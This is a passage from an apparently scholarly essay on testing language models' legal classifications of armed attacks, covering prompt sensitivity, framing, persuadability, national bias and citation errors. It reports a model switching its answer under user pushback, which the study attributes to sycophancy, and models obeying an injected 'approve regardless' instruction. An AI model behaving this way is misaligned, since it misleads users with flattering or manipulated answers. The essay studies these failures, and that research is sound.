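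The results on wording matter more for the grid case than the correlations do, because international lawyers don't ask how the public understands "armed attack" but may well ask a model questions that contain "not" or "agree". Waldon, Schneider and colleagues, in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, made small changes to Newsom's queries and got opposite answers. The danger is greater when users want a particular answer, since they can deliberately reword a query to get it, which critics call "prompt shopping". Consistent answers would not be enough to justify relying on a model either. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, argue that the case for using models in interpretation rests on faulty premises about what their answers measure.

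### Why emotional stories changed so little

Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, found nearly the opposite when they tested a different kind of irrelevant change. They gave eight models nine decisions about loans, emergency care and university grades, each with explicit rules. In one, a lender requires a credit score of at least 680 and the applicant has 672. Some prompts added a vivid story of hardship and danger, while others added a passage of about the same length on a dull subject such as a botanical garden. Across more than 14,000 answers, the emotional stories changed the share of favourable decisions by −0.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.4). The decision differed in only 2.9% of matched pairs, with about as many changes in each direction.

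When the researchers changed a decisive fact, for example by raising the credit score to 700, the models responded correctly 82% of the time, so they were not just repeating themselves. Chun and Elkins estimate that the stories had about a hundredth of the effect that framing typically has on people. That comparison relies on older experiments, since no people judged these nine cases.

One side experiment shows why a tester should report both the net change in decisions and the flip rate. More manipulative stories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the share of favourable decisions by only 0.6 percentage points, yet the reported flip rate was 43%. If about a third of decisions are favourable, randomly pairing answers from unrelated cases would produce a flip rate of about 44%, so the researchers may have mismatched the pairs. If the pairs were correct, the stories made the decisions very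 unstable without favouring either side.

The use of newer models may not explain why Chun and Elkins found so little movement and Purushothama and colleagues found so much. Chun and Elkins's eight models included Llama-3-8B, a 2024 model whose decisions the stories did not shift at all on average. A close relative of that model was one of those that gave the same answer regardless of the input in the insurance test. Newer models do seem to cope better with rewording. Purushothama and colleagues mention a 2026 follow-up, led by Dawson Petersen, in which GPT-5 was fairly robust when it reasoned before answering, although its answers still diverged from people's. But better robustness to rewording need not mean better judgment. In *When Reasoning Becomes Overthinking*, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than the older GPT-4.1 at classifying employment-contract clauses because they were too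 critical of ambiguous terms.

The scoring method may also matter. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that much apparent sensitivity to prompts disappeared when a model grader replaced rigid scoring, which can mark a correct answer wrong because of its phrasing. Rigid scoring probably explains little of the insurance result, because the insurance researchers compared their first-word method with verdicts they extracted by hand and found the first-word method more reliable.

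The kind of change matters more. Chun and Elkins also added a one-line instruction to approve the request regardless. Favourable decisions rose from 34% to 85%, and only Claude Haiku 4.5 was essentially unaffected. Models whose decisions didn't change in response to a harrowing story still followed a direct instruction. Rewording the question is a different kind of change, because the model has to work out what "yes" would mean before it can answer.

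Clear rules probably help too, since a story can't raise a credit score from 672 to the required 680. In three cases with vaguer criteria, Chun and Elkins found that favourable decisions rose by 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to +7.1. One of these cases asked whether a student had made "substantial progress", a criterion much closer to "scale and effects" than a credit score is. Favourable decisions in that case rose by 8.2 points, though the interval just included zero.

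*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) tested 22 models on moral dilemmas that no rule settled. Vivid descriptions of suffering, or making the victim a relative, usually made the models 5 to 15 points more willing to break a moral rule. Many people think suffering and family ties are morally relevant, so these shifts aren't clearly errors.

| Experiment | How clear the rule is | What changed | Result |
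|---|---|---|---|
| Purushothama and colleagues | Disputed word in a policy | Form of the question | Frequent flips |
| Chun and Elkins, main test | Explicit criteria | Emotional story | Almost no shift |
| Chun and Elkins, vaguer cases | Matter of judgment | Emotional story | Small, uncertain shift |
| Sauter and Schirmer | No decisive rule | Suffering or family ties | Mostly 5 to 15 points |

None of these experiments reworded questions about clear rules, so they can't separate the effect of a clear rule from the effect of the kind of change made.

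An experiment in international criminal law suggests that even a non-numerical standard can prevent sympathy for a defendant from affecting a model's decision. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o an appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier study. The appeal came from a real case at the Yugoslavia war-crimes tribunal, about a general who had supplied an army that committed atrocities. The question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he had specifically directed his help towards the crimes. Some versions included a precedent that required such proof, and others a precedent that did not. The defendant was either a remorseful Croat or an unrepentant Serb. GPT-4o followed the precedent regardless of the defendant's character, as law students had done, while the federal judges tended to favour the sympathetic defendant. Other models largely behaved like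 GPT-4o. However, the prompt supplied a precedent on the exact point in dispute, and the grid case has none.

### Better advocates and the order of arguments

Government lawyers rarely give a model bare facts. They may paste in a memo from one side or both. Unlike a change of name, the arguments in a memo are relevant, because a good judge should be open to persuasion by a better argument. But a judge should not simply follow the more skilful advocate.

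Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested this balance on 15 appeals that had divided the judges, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models wrote arguments for both sides. The judges were 20 models or versions of a model with different reasoning settings, including versions of three of the advocates. Each judge decided 1,200 trials in which two of the four advocates argued against each other. Every advocate appeared at random on either side, so a judge that ignored the arguments would let each win about half the time. If one advocate wins *m*<sub>1</sub> of *n* trials against another that wins *m*<sub>2</sub>, the persuadability of the judge is

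$$p = \frac{|m_1 - m_2|}{2n}$$

This is the stronger advocate's win rate minus one half, and it was above zero for every judge. GPT-5.1, the strongest advocate, usually won between about 63% and 90% of trials against GPT-4o, the weakest, depending on the judge. For the large Claude, Gemini and GPT judges, the range was 66% to 79%.

A low score can mean that a judge model has its own view, or that it can't distinguish good arguments from bad ones. The second explanation probably applies to GPT-5 Nano with minimal reasoning, which had one of the lowest scores but changed its answer 82% of the time when shown only an argument against its earlier decision. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with its larger reasoning budget, changed its answer only 7% of the time.

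The strength of the arguments is hard to judge. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on which was more persuasive in only 100. Both graduates and the judge models rated GPT-5.1 highest overall, but only the judge models put GPT-4o last. Legal content did play some part, since advocates that had seen a summary of the arguments from the real case beat the same models without the summary in all eight comparisons, usually by a small margin.

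The order of the arguments, by contrast, is plainly irrelevant. When Suttle and Lillis reversed it, the winner changed in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge. They compared these figures with how consistently each judge answered when it saw no arguments. But two runs can disagree more often than a judge departs from its usual answer. If a judge's average consistency is *s*, the earlier formula for two users puts the rate of disagreement between runs at no more than 2*s*(1 − *s*). The lowest possible rate is 1 − *s*, which occurs if a few cases account for all the instability. The last column of the table applies these limits to their figures.

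| Judge model | Winner changed after reversal | Expected from rerunning alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger reasoning budget | 18% | 3–6% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17% | 7–13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, larger reasoning budget | 11% | 8–15% |
| Magistral Small | 38% | 29–41% |
| GPT-5 Nano, minimal reasoning | 58% | 28–40% |

On this estimate, the order clearly affected Claude Sonnet and GPT-5 Nano, while the result for Gemini could be due to chance. Magistral's reversals also fall within the expected range, but it chose the side presented first in only about 40% of trials, which would rarely happen by chance, so the order affected it too. The comparison with reruns is rough, because a model may be less stable when weighing two closely matched arguments than when given only the facts. Rerunning the same arguments in the same order would settle the question.

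Models can respond differently to pressure from a user than to a contest between advocates. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the facts and an argument against its earlier decision in a new prompt, it switched sides in 11% of trials. When the prompt also contained its earlier answer, with the argument as the user's reply, it switched in 55%. GPT-5.1's rate fell from 17% to 11%. Suttle and Lillis attribute Claude's behaviour to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users. A test that uses only fresh conversations would therefore not measure how a model responds when a user objects to its first answer.

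### Which states are involved and which language the user writes in

The UN Charter's ban on force protects every member equally, so the classification of an operation should not depend on whether the user likes the attacker. Models may still treat states differently, because much of their training text is partisan. Chun and Elkins cite a 2025 experiment by Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale in which four models gave largely similar evaluations of texts with no named author, but the evaluations changed sharply when the writer was identified as, for example, a person from China. The war-crimes experiment gives little evidence about the effect of nationality because it changed the defendant's nationality and remorse together, and the two effects could have cancelled out.

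To test the effect of identity, the tester can run the case twice with two real countries, switching which one attacks. If the model finds an armed attack in 70% of runs when China attacks the United States and in 50% when the United States attacks China, the identities account for about 20 points. A version with neutral labels then provides a baseline for judging which of the two rates is unusual. The tester should also include a pair with no obvious rivalry, such as Brazil and Canada, to see whether real names alone change the answers. Real names also make the model more likely to connect the case with a real event, or to reject the facts, as happened in the experiment by Abboud and colleagues. The tester should therefore count refusals and rejected facts as separate outcomes.

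A change of perspective keeps the facts and the countries fixed but varies whether the user claims to advise State A's government or State B's. The model's advice may reasonably differ in emphasis, but its classification should stay the same. The prompt must ask for the model's own assessment, because a user who asks for the best case for State A wants one-sided arguments.

A state's identity is sometimes relevant. If a user asks how France would classify the grid case, the model should apply France's national position, under which an operation without physical damage may count as force. For Finland, it should apply a stricter view of armed attack. If a prompt only names the United States as the victim and the model switches to the American reading of "armed attack", the switch may be a sensible guess about what the user wants, or it may be bias. The tester can avoid this ambiguity by fixing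 the reading in the prompt before changing the names. Names can also suggest facts, such as how well a country could police its networks, so the grid case states that State C was able to investigate.

In the best-known test of query language, from 2023, Christoph Steinert and Daniel Kazenwadel asked GPT-3.5 how many people had died in particular airstrikes, using Hebrew and Arabic for Israeli strikes and Turkish and Kurdish for Turkish ones. Its estimates were about a third lower in the attacker's language than in the language of the people attacked. The result is now mainly of historical interest because GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, and no one seems to have run a similar test of current models on force or armed attack. The study also measured factual estimates, whereas the grid case states how many patients died, so any remaining difference between languages would come from how the model applies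 the law.

Translation can introduce a legal difference. The UN Charter is equally authentic in Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. The English text of Article 51 uses "armed attack", while the French uses *agression armée*, which sounds closer to "armed aggression". Lawyers presume that the versions mean the same thing, so a competent answer should not depend on the language. A tester should use the official wording in each language and have bilingual lawyers check the rest. If only the French answers differ, the tester should first check whether *agression armée* caused the difference.

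### Three paired prompts for the grid case

The three pairs below use the question about armed attack, with an instruction to follow the International Court's reading. Each changes one irrelevant feature.

| Feature | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Did State B suffer an armed attack within the meaning of Article 51?" | "Did State A's operation fall short of an armed attack within the meaning of Article 51?" |
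| Parties | State A attacks State B | The labels A and B change places throughout |
| Pressure | "My director is travelling this week and wants the opinion by Thursday." | "My director is sure this was an armed attack and wants the opinion to agree." |

In the second wording, "no" means there was an armed attack, so the tester has to reverse those answers before comparing them. The pressure comes from a director rather than from State B's government because a declaration by that government could matter legally in collective self-defence. The sentence about travel, like the botanical garden, is a control, because adding any sentence might change the answers.

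Suppose the tester runs each version 100 times and gets these invented results:

| Version | Runs that find an armed attack |
|---|---|
| Original, first batch | 58 |
| Original, second batch | 62 |
| "Fall short" wording | 41 |
| Labels swapped | 60 |
| Director travelling | 61 |
| Director wants agreement | 83 |

With 100 runs of each version, chance alone can produce gaps of up to about 14 points. Swapping the labels made no detectable difference, though this is not evidence about real countries. The new wording lowered the share by about 19 points and changed the most common answer from "yes" to "no", so it counts as a flip. The director's opinion had a larger effect, raising the share by 22 points compared with the travel sentence, but it doesn't count as a flip because most runs found an armed attack in both versions.

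The insurance results show how much depends on the particular rewording, so the tester should try at least ten pairs of each kind and report the average and worst results. Another version of the prompt should describe the director as sure that this was not an armed attack. If the share then falls well below 60%, the model is following the user. If it rises again, the model may be reacting to the words "armed attack" wherever they appear. In some runs, the user should also object to the model's first answer, and the conversation should continue from there.

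Eleven versions of one case are too few for a useful flip rate, since each counts for 9 percentage points. An overall rate requires many separate cases, but running the same pairs on the opened dam and the defaced website would still show how rewording affects answers about clear cases, which the published experiments did not test. If the "fall short" wording changes the answers only on the 36-hour outage, the wording probably matters there because the threshold is unclear. If it also changes them on the dam, where 900 people died, the model is probably misreading the question.

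## When a model's classification can be relied on

Whether a model's test results are good enough depends on how its answers will be used. The model in the earlier invented example often changed its answer when the tester reworded the question or mentioned what the director wanted. A legal adviser could still use such a model to draw up a reading list, but a government would be reckless to let it decide whether to retaliate.

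Researchers at the University of Amsterdam studying legal chatbots in military institutions anticipate that commanders could ask GenAI.mil, or its Dutch counterpart DefGPT, for their state's legal position, an assessment of a planned operation, or a report afterwards with legal conclusions. The table compares four uses of an answer about the grid case.

| Use | Evidence needed first | Cost of leaning wrongly towards "armed attack" | Cost of leaning wrongly towards "no" |
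|---|---|---|---|
| Finding sources | The sources exist, support the point and include the important ones | A memo cites support that isn't there | A memo misses support for self-defence |
| Listing rival arguments | Experts on each side accept the model's version of their case | The case for restraint looks too weak | The case for self-defence looks too weak |
| Provisional classification | The model passes the tests on clear cases, consistency, wording and pressure, and advisers who see its answer don't simply adopt it | Officials plan for force on a poor legal basis | State B never declares an armed attack, so its allies can't join its defence |
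| Triggering a response | Almost no false alarms across thousands of varied incidents | Unlawful force, which may entitle State A to fight back | State B fails to stop an attack that is still under way |

The two costs determine how sure someone needs to be before acting on a "yes". Let *c*<sub>Y</sub> be the cost of acting on a false "yes", *c*<sub>N</sub> the cost of ignoring a true one, and *p* the probability that the "yes" is right. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c*<sub>Y</sub> and ignoring the answer has an expected cost of *p* × *c*<sub>N</sub>, so acting is better only if

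$$p > \frac{c_Y}{c_Y + c_N}$$

If a false "yes" is nine times as harmful as a missed one, relying on a "yes" is justified only when *p*, the probability that it is correct, exceeds 90%. This rule works well for checking sources, because a citation either supports a point or doesn't. It is much less useful for a contested legal threshold. A 60–40 panel split on whether an armed attack occurred doesn't mean that State B's use of force would have a 60% chance of being lawful, and later events are unlikely to settle the question.

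### Finding sources

Two American law professors tried this use in 2025 by questioning ChatGPT and Meta AI about customary international law. Because custom comes from the practice of states, a good answer needs evidence from many governments. Both chatbots did fairly well on the rules themselves. They correctly answered that custom prohibits torture but not the death penalty, and that it doesn't give coastal states a territorial sea of fifteen nautical miles. ChatGPT even found a Nigerian anti-torture law from 2017.

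Problems appeared when the professors asked the models for evidence. ChatGPT had listed Australia among the states that objected to Peru's claim to a territorial sea of 200 nautical miles. The sources it gave showed only that Australia supports a twelve-mile territorial sea of its own, and it withdrew the claim when the professors pressed further. They also asked which governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America accept that a state is responsible for armed groups it controls. For all of them, ChatGPT cited a single report, a set of guidelines on equality for gay and transgender people in Africa that contained no government's view on the question. Meta AI described the *Nicaragua* case, the source of the "scale and effects" test, as a US Supreme Court case from 2001.

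This was an informal trial of two chatbots that newer models have replaced, and the professors didn't count errors. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) measured a similar tendency on American case law. The test used 5,314 passages in which a court cites an earlier case, with the description of that case's holding (what it decided) removed. Models picked the missing holding from a list. In 1,670 of the passages, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, so that "none of these" became the correct answer. Six generative models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those passages. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so least often and GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, most often. The models ran with little or no reasoning, so they might do better with more.

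A cautious model can also reject correct holdings. Jev, the model that attaches a probability to each verdict, picked a wrong holding in 30% of those passages, but it also rejected the right one in 26% of the passages that had one. Every generative model rejected the right holding less than 8% of the time. Accepting Gemini's answer only when a model of Jev's type agreed with it halved the wrong citations but required more manual checks. Demir counts a wrong citation as *k* times as bad as an unnecessary check, and tries values of 1, 5 and 10 because nobody has measured *k* for legal research. With *k* at 10, the formula above implies that an adviser should skip the check only when at least 91% sure of the citation. A memo on the use of force would presumably justify a higher *k*.

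Models can do only some of the checking. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and had five models look for them. GPT-5, working through several steps for each excerpt, caught 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that were correct, was only 55.0%. Together, these figures imply that about six in ten of its flags were wrong.

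None of these tests covers the use of force, but a tester can easily build one that does. The model would list every national position on cyber operations that cause no physical damage, and the tester would compare the list with CCDCOE's collection and count the positions that the model invented, misread or left out. Omissions deserve the most attention, because an adviser who opens every cited source will discover an invented position but not a missing one. Using a model to list national positions is reasonable, even if it fails most of the other tests, provided the adviser opens every source and also searches independently.

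### Listing rival arguments

A model that lists arguments leaves the decision to the reader, so it can be useful even when its classification is unstable. But it may argue better for one side than for the other. In two of four tasks, Abboud and colleagues asked models to defend the aggressor or the target, then swapped the two countries' roles and compared the answers. All seven models treated pairs of countries in conflict or tension less evenly than fictional pairs or pairs without a recent conflict. The gap across all tasks was between 0.5 and 2.1 points on a 15-point scale.

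Some of the unevenness had nothing to do with politics. The quality of the arguments often differed even between fictional countries, and rewording only the prompt's opening sentence also produced substantial differences. Swapping the countries added 1.24 points to these differences. The study tested only open-weight models, seven in all, with reasoning switched off or set low. The adviser can still take an easy precaution by first asking for the arguments with the parties labelled A and B, then checking what changes when the real countries are named.

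To test this use on the grid case, experts who answered "no" should grade the model's argument for "no", and those who answered "yes" should grade its argument for "yes". The clear cases are also useful tests, because a model can produce a fluent argument that opening the dam, which killed 900 people, was not an armed attack. If the model doesn't add that almost no lawyer would accept this argument, its list makes a settled question look open.

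### A provisional classification

A one-word answer in a memo is riskier than a list of arguments, because the reader may not realise there was anything to argue about. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* calls this problem ambiguity collapse. It occurs when a term has several legitimate interpretations and a model settles on one, bypassing the debate and justification through which people normally work out what the term means. Four of the nine risks the paper describes are especially relevant to legal thresholds.

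A bare "yes" or "no" from a model can cause epistemic narrowing, in which the reader loses sight of the alternatives. A planner who reads only that State B suffered an armed attack doesn't learn that the answer might be the opposite under the International Court's reading, or that the case is borderline on either reading. A bare answer can also involve normative smuggling, in which a value judgment looks like a neutral finding. Whether a 36-hour outage is grave enough to count as an armed attack depends partly on how one weighs hardship for civilians against the danger of a wider war, and a bare "yes" doesn't show how they were weighed.

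The paper also warns that authority over a term's meaning can move from people who answer for their interpretations to the companies that design and deploy models. This is a particular concern in international law, where states have the authority to interpret the rules. The remaining risk is interpretive lock-in, in which an early answer becomes the default. For example, a ministry's first memo on a power cut might adopt the model's reading, and later memos might copy it. Because states' statements and actions help form customary law, a reading that nobody at the ministry chose could eventually count as evidence of what the law is.

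The two law professors expect users to treat chatbots' answers as the law itself, even where international lawyers would disagree. They also suspect, though they say they have no data to prove it, that the answers depend more on how much text supports a view than on who wrote it, which would favour scholars and campaigning organisations over governments. If so, they fear, governments would have a reason to flood the internet with their preferred readings. A state that often attacks power grids could sponsor dozens of articles arguing that a temporary outage is never an armed attack. A tester could look for signs of such a campaign by running the same private cases on each new model. If the answers change while national positions and expert opinion stay the same, the training data is one possible cause.

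Human advisers also settle doubtful questions, often inconsistently, as the experts on proportionality and the federal judges in the car-accident exercise did. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* accepts that people do this constantly but describes three differences. Models are cheap to use and always available, so any tendency they have affects a huge number of answers. Users often take a model's polished answer as final, but are perhaps more likely to treat a person's answer as something to think about. And institutions usually settle meanings through procedures with named decision-makers, recorded reasons and a way to object.

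When many governments rely on the same model, they can miss that a legal question is contested. If ten governments each consulted a randomly chosen lawyer, and 60% of lawyers would answer "yes" and 40% "no", the chance that all ten would hear "yes" is 0.6%. The disagreement would warn them that the question was open. If all ten consulted the same stable model, they would all get the same answer and no such warning. Asking a second model would help only a little, since models tend to share errors.

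The other two differences are less clear-cut in this field. A junior officer may treat a senior lawyer's opinion as final too. Legal advice on the use of force is often secret, and courts seldom review it, so outsiders have little chance to object. A minister can still ask the adviser for reasons and hold the adviser to them later, while a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer. But a tester can put the same question to a model a hundred times and publish the results, and a legal adviser would not agree to that.

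In practice, the important comparison is between advisers who use the model and those who don't. A tester could randomly divide legal advisers into three groups and ask them to classify the grid case. One group would see only the facts, another would also see a model's memo concluding "yes", and the third would see an equally good memo concluding "no". Suppose 60% of the first group found an armed attack, compared with 75% of those who saw the "yes" memo and 45% of those who saw the "no" memo. Changing the memo's conclusion from "no" to "yes" would then have raised the share finding an armed attack by 30 percentage points. That would be worrying if rewording the question changed the model's conclusion. Nobody appears to have run this experiment on the armed-attack threshold.

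*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* describes a safeguard from content moderation in which a model judges a post against several paraphrases of the same policy and sends it to a person if the verdicts differ. In the grid case, this would catch only incidents close to the model's own threshold. In the test on American appeals, Claude 3.5 gave identical answers to most questions that had divided a court, so this safeguard could easily have failed to send many of them to a person.

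A model that passes the tests in the table could reasonably give a lawyer a first classification to review, as long as it answers under both readings and states how lawyers are divided. The invented model wouldn't qualify, because a change of wording or a director's opinion moved its share of "yes" answers by about 20 points. A lawyer who received only one answer couldn't tell that this had happened.

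### Triggering a response

In *Computer Says, “War”*, Erskine and Miller distinguish two ways AI could enter decisions to use force: automated self-defence and systems that support human decision-makers. Either would have to determine whether an armed attack occurred and whether the response meets two further requirements of self-defence, necessity and proportionality. A response is necessary if the state has no reasonable alternative to force, and proportionate if it is not excessive for defending against the attack.

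Correctly classifying the outage in the grid case as an armed attack doesn't establish that State B may strike back. The power comes back after 36 hours, and Roscini explains that if an attack is over and no others are reasonably foreseeable, a forcible response is lawful only within a reasonable time. After that, it becomes a prohibited reprisal. If the outage was part of a campaign, State B may use force to prevent the next attack.

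Roscini grants that AI could help with such questions. It could estimate whether an attack is likely to recur or whether measures short of force would stop it, simulate the consequences of different responses, and predict harm to civilians and the environment. It could do this without anger or pride, and quickly, which is valuable in a cyberattack. Most of these benefits concern factual predictions. Roscini is more doubtful about AI applying legal standards such as "reasonable" and "excessive", which seem hard to translate into computer code.

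Language models have weakened that objection, because a model can apply the word "excessive" without anyone writing a formula for it. But the model's threshold is then encoded in billions of parameters that lawyers cannot interpret, so testing is the only practical way to find it. Roscini's concern about data remains more persuasive. States have suffered relatively few armed attacks since 1945, in very different circumstances, so a system has few examples to learn from. A system could also mistake unusual network activity for an impending attack, and an enemy could deliberately deceive it about who was responsible.

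False alarms are also hard to avoid because armed attacks are rare. Suppose a system screens 10,000 cyber incidents a year, two of which are armed attacks. It recognises both and wrongly flags only one in a thousand of the others. It will raise about twelve alarms, ten of them false. By the formula used earlier for clear cases, the system would have to classify about 3,800 varied incidents without a mistake to show that its error rate was that low. Even then, the result would cover only incidents that lawyers agree are not armed attacks.

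Roscini also worries that prediction will stretch the right of self-defence. If a system forecasts that a hostile leader will attack eventually, someone may argue for removing that leader now. Roscini answers that a forecast is not certain, and that the further away the attack is, the more time there is to prevent it peacefully. The article's example of human restraint is a Soviet officer who in 1962 refused to approve the launch of a nuclear torpedo while American depth charges were exploding around his submarine. But in 1988 the crew of an American warship mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people.

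That incident is one of the few guides to how much care the law requires. One of the two professors who tested ChatGPT on custom has examined how much care states must take when they let AI make or inform decisions to use force. Neither the UN Charter nor the general rules on state responsibility sets a standard. Any mistaken use of force might be unlawful, however careful the state was. But after the 1988 incident, the United States suggested that a factual mistake might not make it legally responsible, and several other governments seemed to agree. The professor tentatively concludes that a state must act in good faith and be objectively reasonable.

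Acting reasonably with an AI system would mean training it on enough good data, testing it in realistic conditions and reviewing its legality as a weapon. One professor argues that a reasonable state would also demand very high confidence in its performance, hire friendly hackers to attack it and test it against other AI systems. If governments think this goes beyond what is reasonable, the professor would have them adopt a stricter standard of "abundance of caution". In one scenario, armed underwater drones mistake the harmless passage of two foreign warships for an imminent attack and sink both. The state that sent the drones should have to show that the error was honest and reasonable.

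This argument covers mistakes of fact, and the grid case has none, since everyone knows what happened. If State B retaliates because its model sets the threshold for an armed attack too low, it has made a mistake of law, and careful testing of the model probably wouldn't excuse it. The International Court has called the requirement of necessity "strict and objective", which also makes it hard for a state to blame the software. Roscini adds that access to AI might raise the standard, because a state has to base its decision on all the information reasonably available to it, and AI makes more available.

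Putting a person between the model and the weapon helps only if that person has time to disagree. Shoker and Dorsey cite reports that some Israeli soldiers had 20 seconds to check a target from a list of 37,000. They argue that a test of a targeting system has to include its operators, the command structure and the speed at which everyone works. They also argue that states should have to prove before deployment that all of these together can comply with the law. These requirements should apply at least as strictly to a decision to start fighting.

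State B has little need to automate the decision to use force, because it can block the servers in State C, disconnect the affected controls and restart its grid without classifying the operation. If it relies on a wrong "no", it will usually lose only some time, but a missile launched on a wrong "yes" can't be called back. None of the tests described so far could justify letting a model trigger the use of force.

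### One correct answer about a boat

The best-known legal answer from a military chatbot makes such caution seem excessive. On 2 September 2025 American forces attacked a boat in the Caribbean that they suspected of carrying drugs. The *Washington Post* and CNN later reported that a second strike had killed two survivors who were clinging to the wreckage. When GenAI.mil opened that December, a user described much the same events as a hypothetical and asked it whether any of the commander's actions violated Defense Department policy.

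The reply called the second strike "an unambiguously illegal order that a service member would be required to disobey". The user posted a screenshot on Reddit. Straight Arrow News found the post and published the original report after a military source with access to the platform said they had received a similar answer from it. In *Hegseth’s New Pentagon AI Is Telling Military Personnel...*, Wilkins brought the story to a wider audience.

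The answer was right, but the rule is among the clearest in the law of war. Just Security's *Unlawful Orders and Killing Shipwrecked Boat Strike Survivors* points out that the *Law of War Manual* uses an order to fire on the shipwrecked as its example of a clearly illegal order. In 1921 a German court convicted men who had fired on survivors in lifeboats, and called the rule "simple" and "universally known". A model could get this right by matching the question to a sentence in the manual. The benchmark by Johns and colleagues tests much the same skill, and the best model scored very highly on it.

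The incident also raised the contested question of whether the US is in an armed conflict, which the published parts of the answer don't mention. The law of armed conflict applies only if it is. The US government says it is in at least one, with 24 Latin American organisations. Just Security's experts say it is in none, because the groups are not organised armed forces in the legal sense and there had been no serious fighting with them. In their view, human rights law governed the killings. GenAI.mil's answer referred to "the laws of armed conflict", apparently presupposing that they applied.

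The unstated assumption made no difference here, because killing the survivors was illegal on either view. In the grid case, a similar assumption about the meaning of "armed attack" could change the answer. A better test of GenAI.mil would have been to ask whether the United States was in an armed conflict with the smugglers. If it had called that answer "unambiguous" as well, users would have learned very little from the word about how settled the law was.

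A single answer is also weak evidence, even about clear rules. By the formula for clear cases, one correct answer is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 21%. People post striking or embarrassing answers, so nobody knows how many other users asked about the boat and got a different answer.

### What to report

Wilkins gives the prompt and part of the reply, but not the model version or the number of attempts. Someone deciding whether to rely on a model's classifications needs more information than that, and a tester can supply most of it on one page.

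| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact name and version, the dates of the runs, the temperature and reasoning settings, any hidden instructions, and whether the model could search the web or a document collection |
| Prompts | The full wording of each question and a few sample cases, with the rest available to reviewers in confidence |
| Runs | The number of fresh conversations per question, the share of each answer, and how many were refusals or rejected the facts |
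| Panel | How many experts answered, how the tester found them, their countries and professions, each group's answers, and the margin of error |
| Rival readings | Results under the International Court's reading and the American one, and which of them the model uses when the prompt names neither |
| Flip rates | The rate for each kind of irrelevant change, the rate for identical reruns, the change in the share of "yes" answers, and the worst single result |
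| Not tested | For example, real country names, other languages, users who object to the first answer, advisers working under time pressure, and any newer version of the model |
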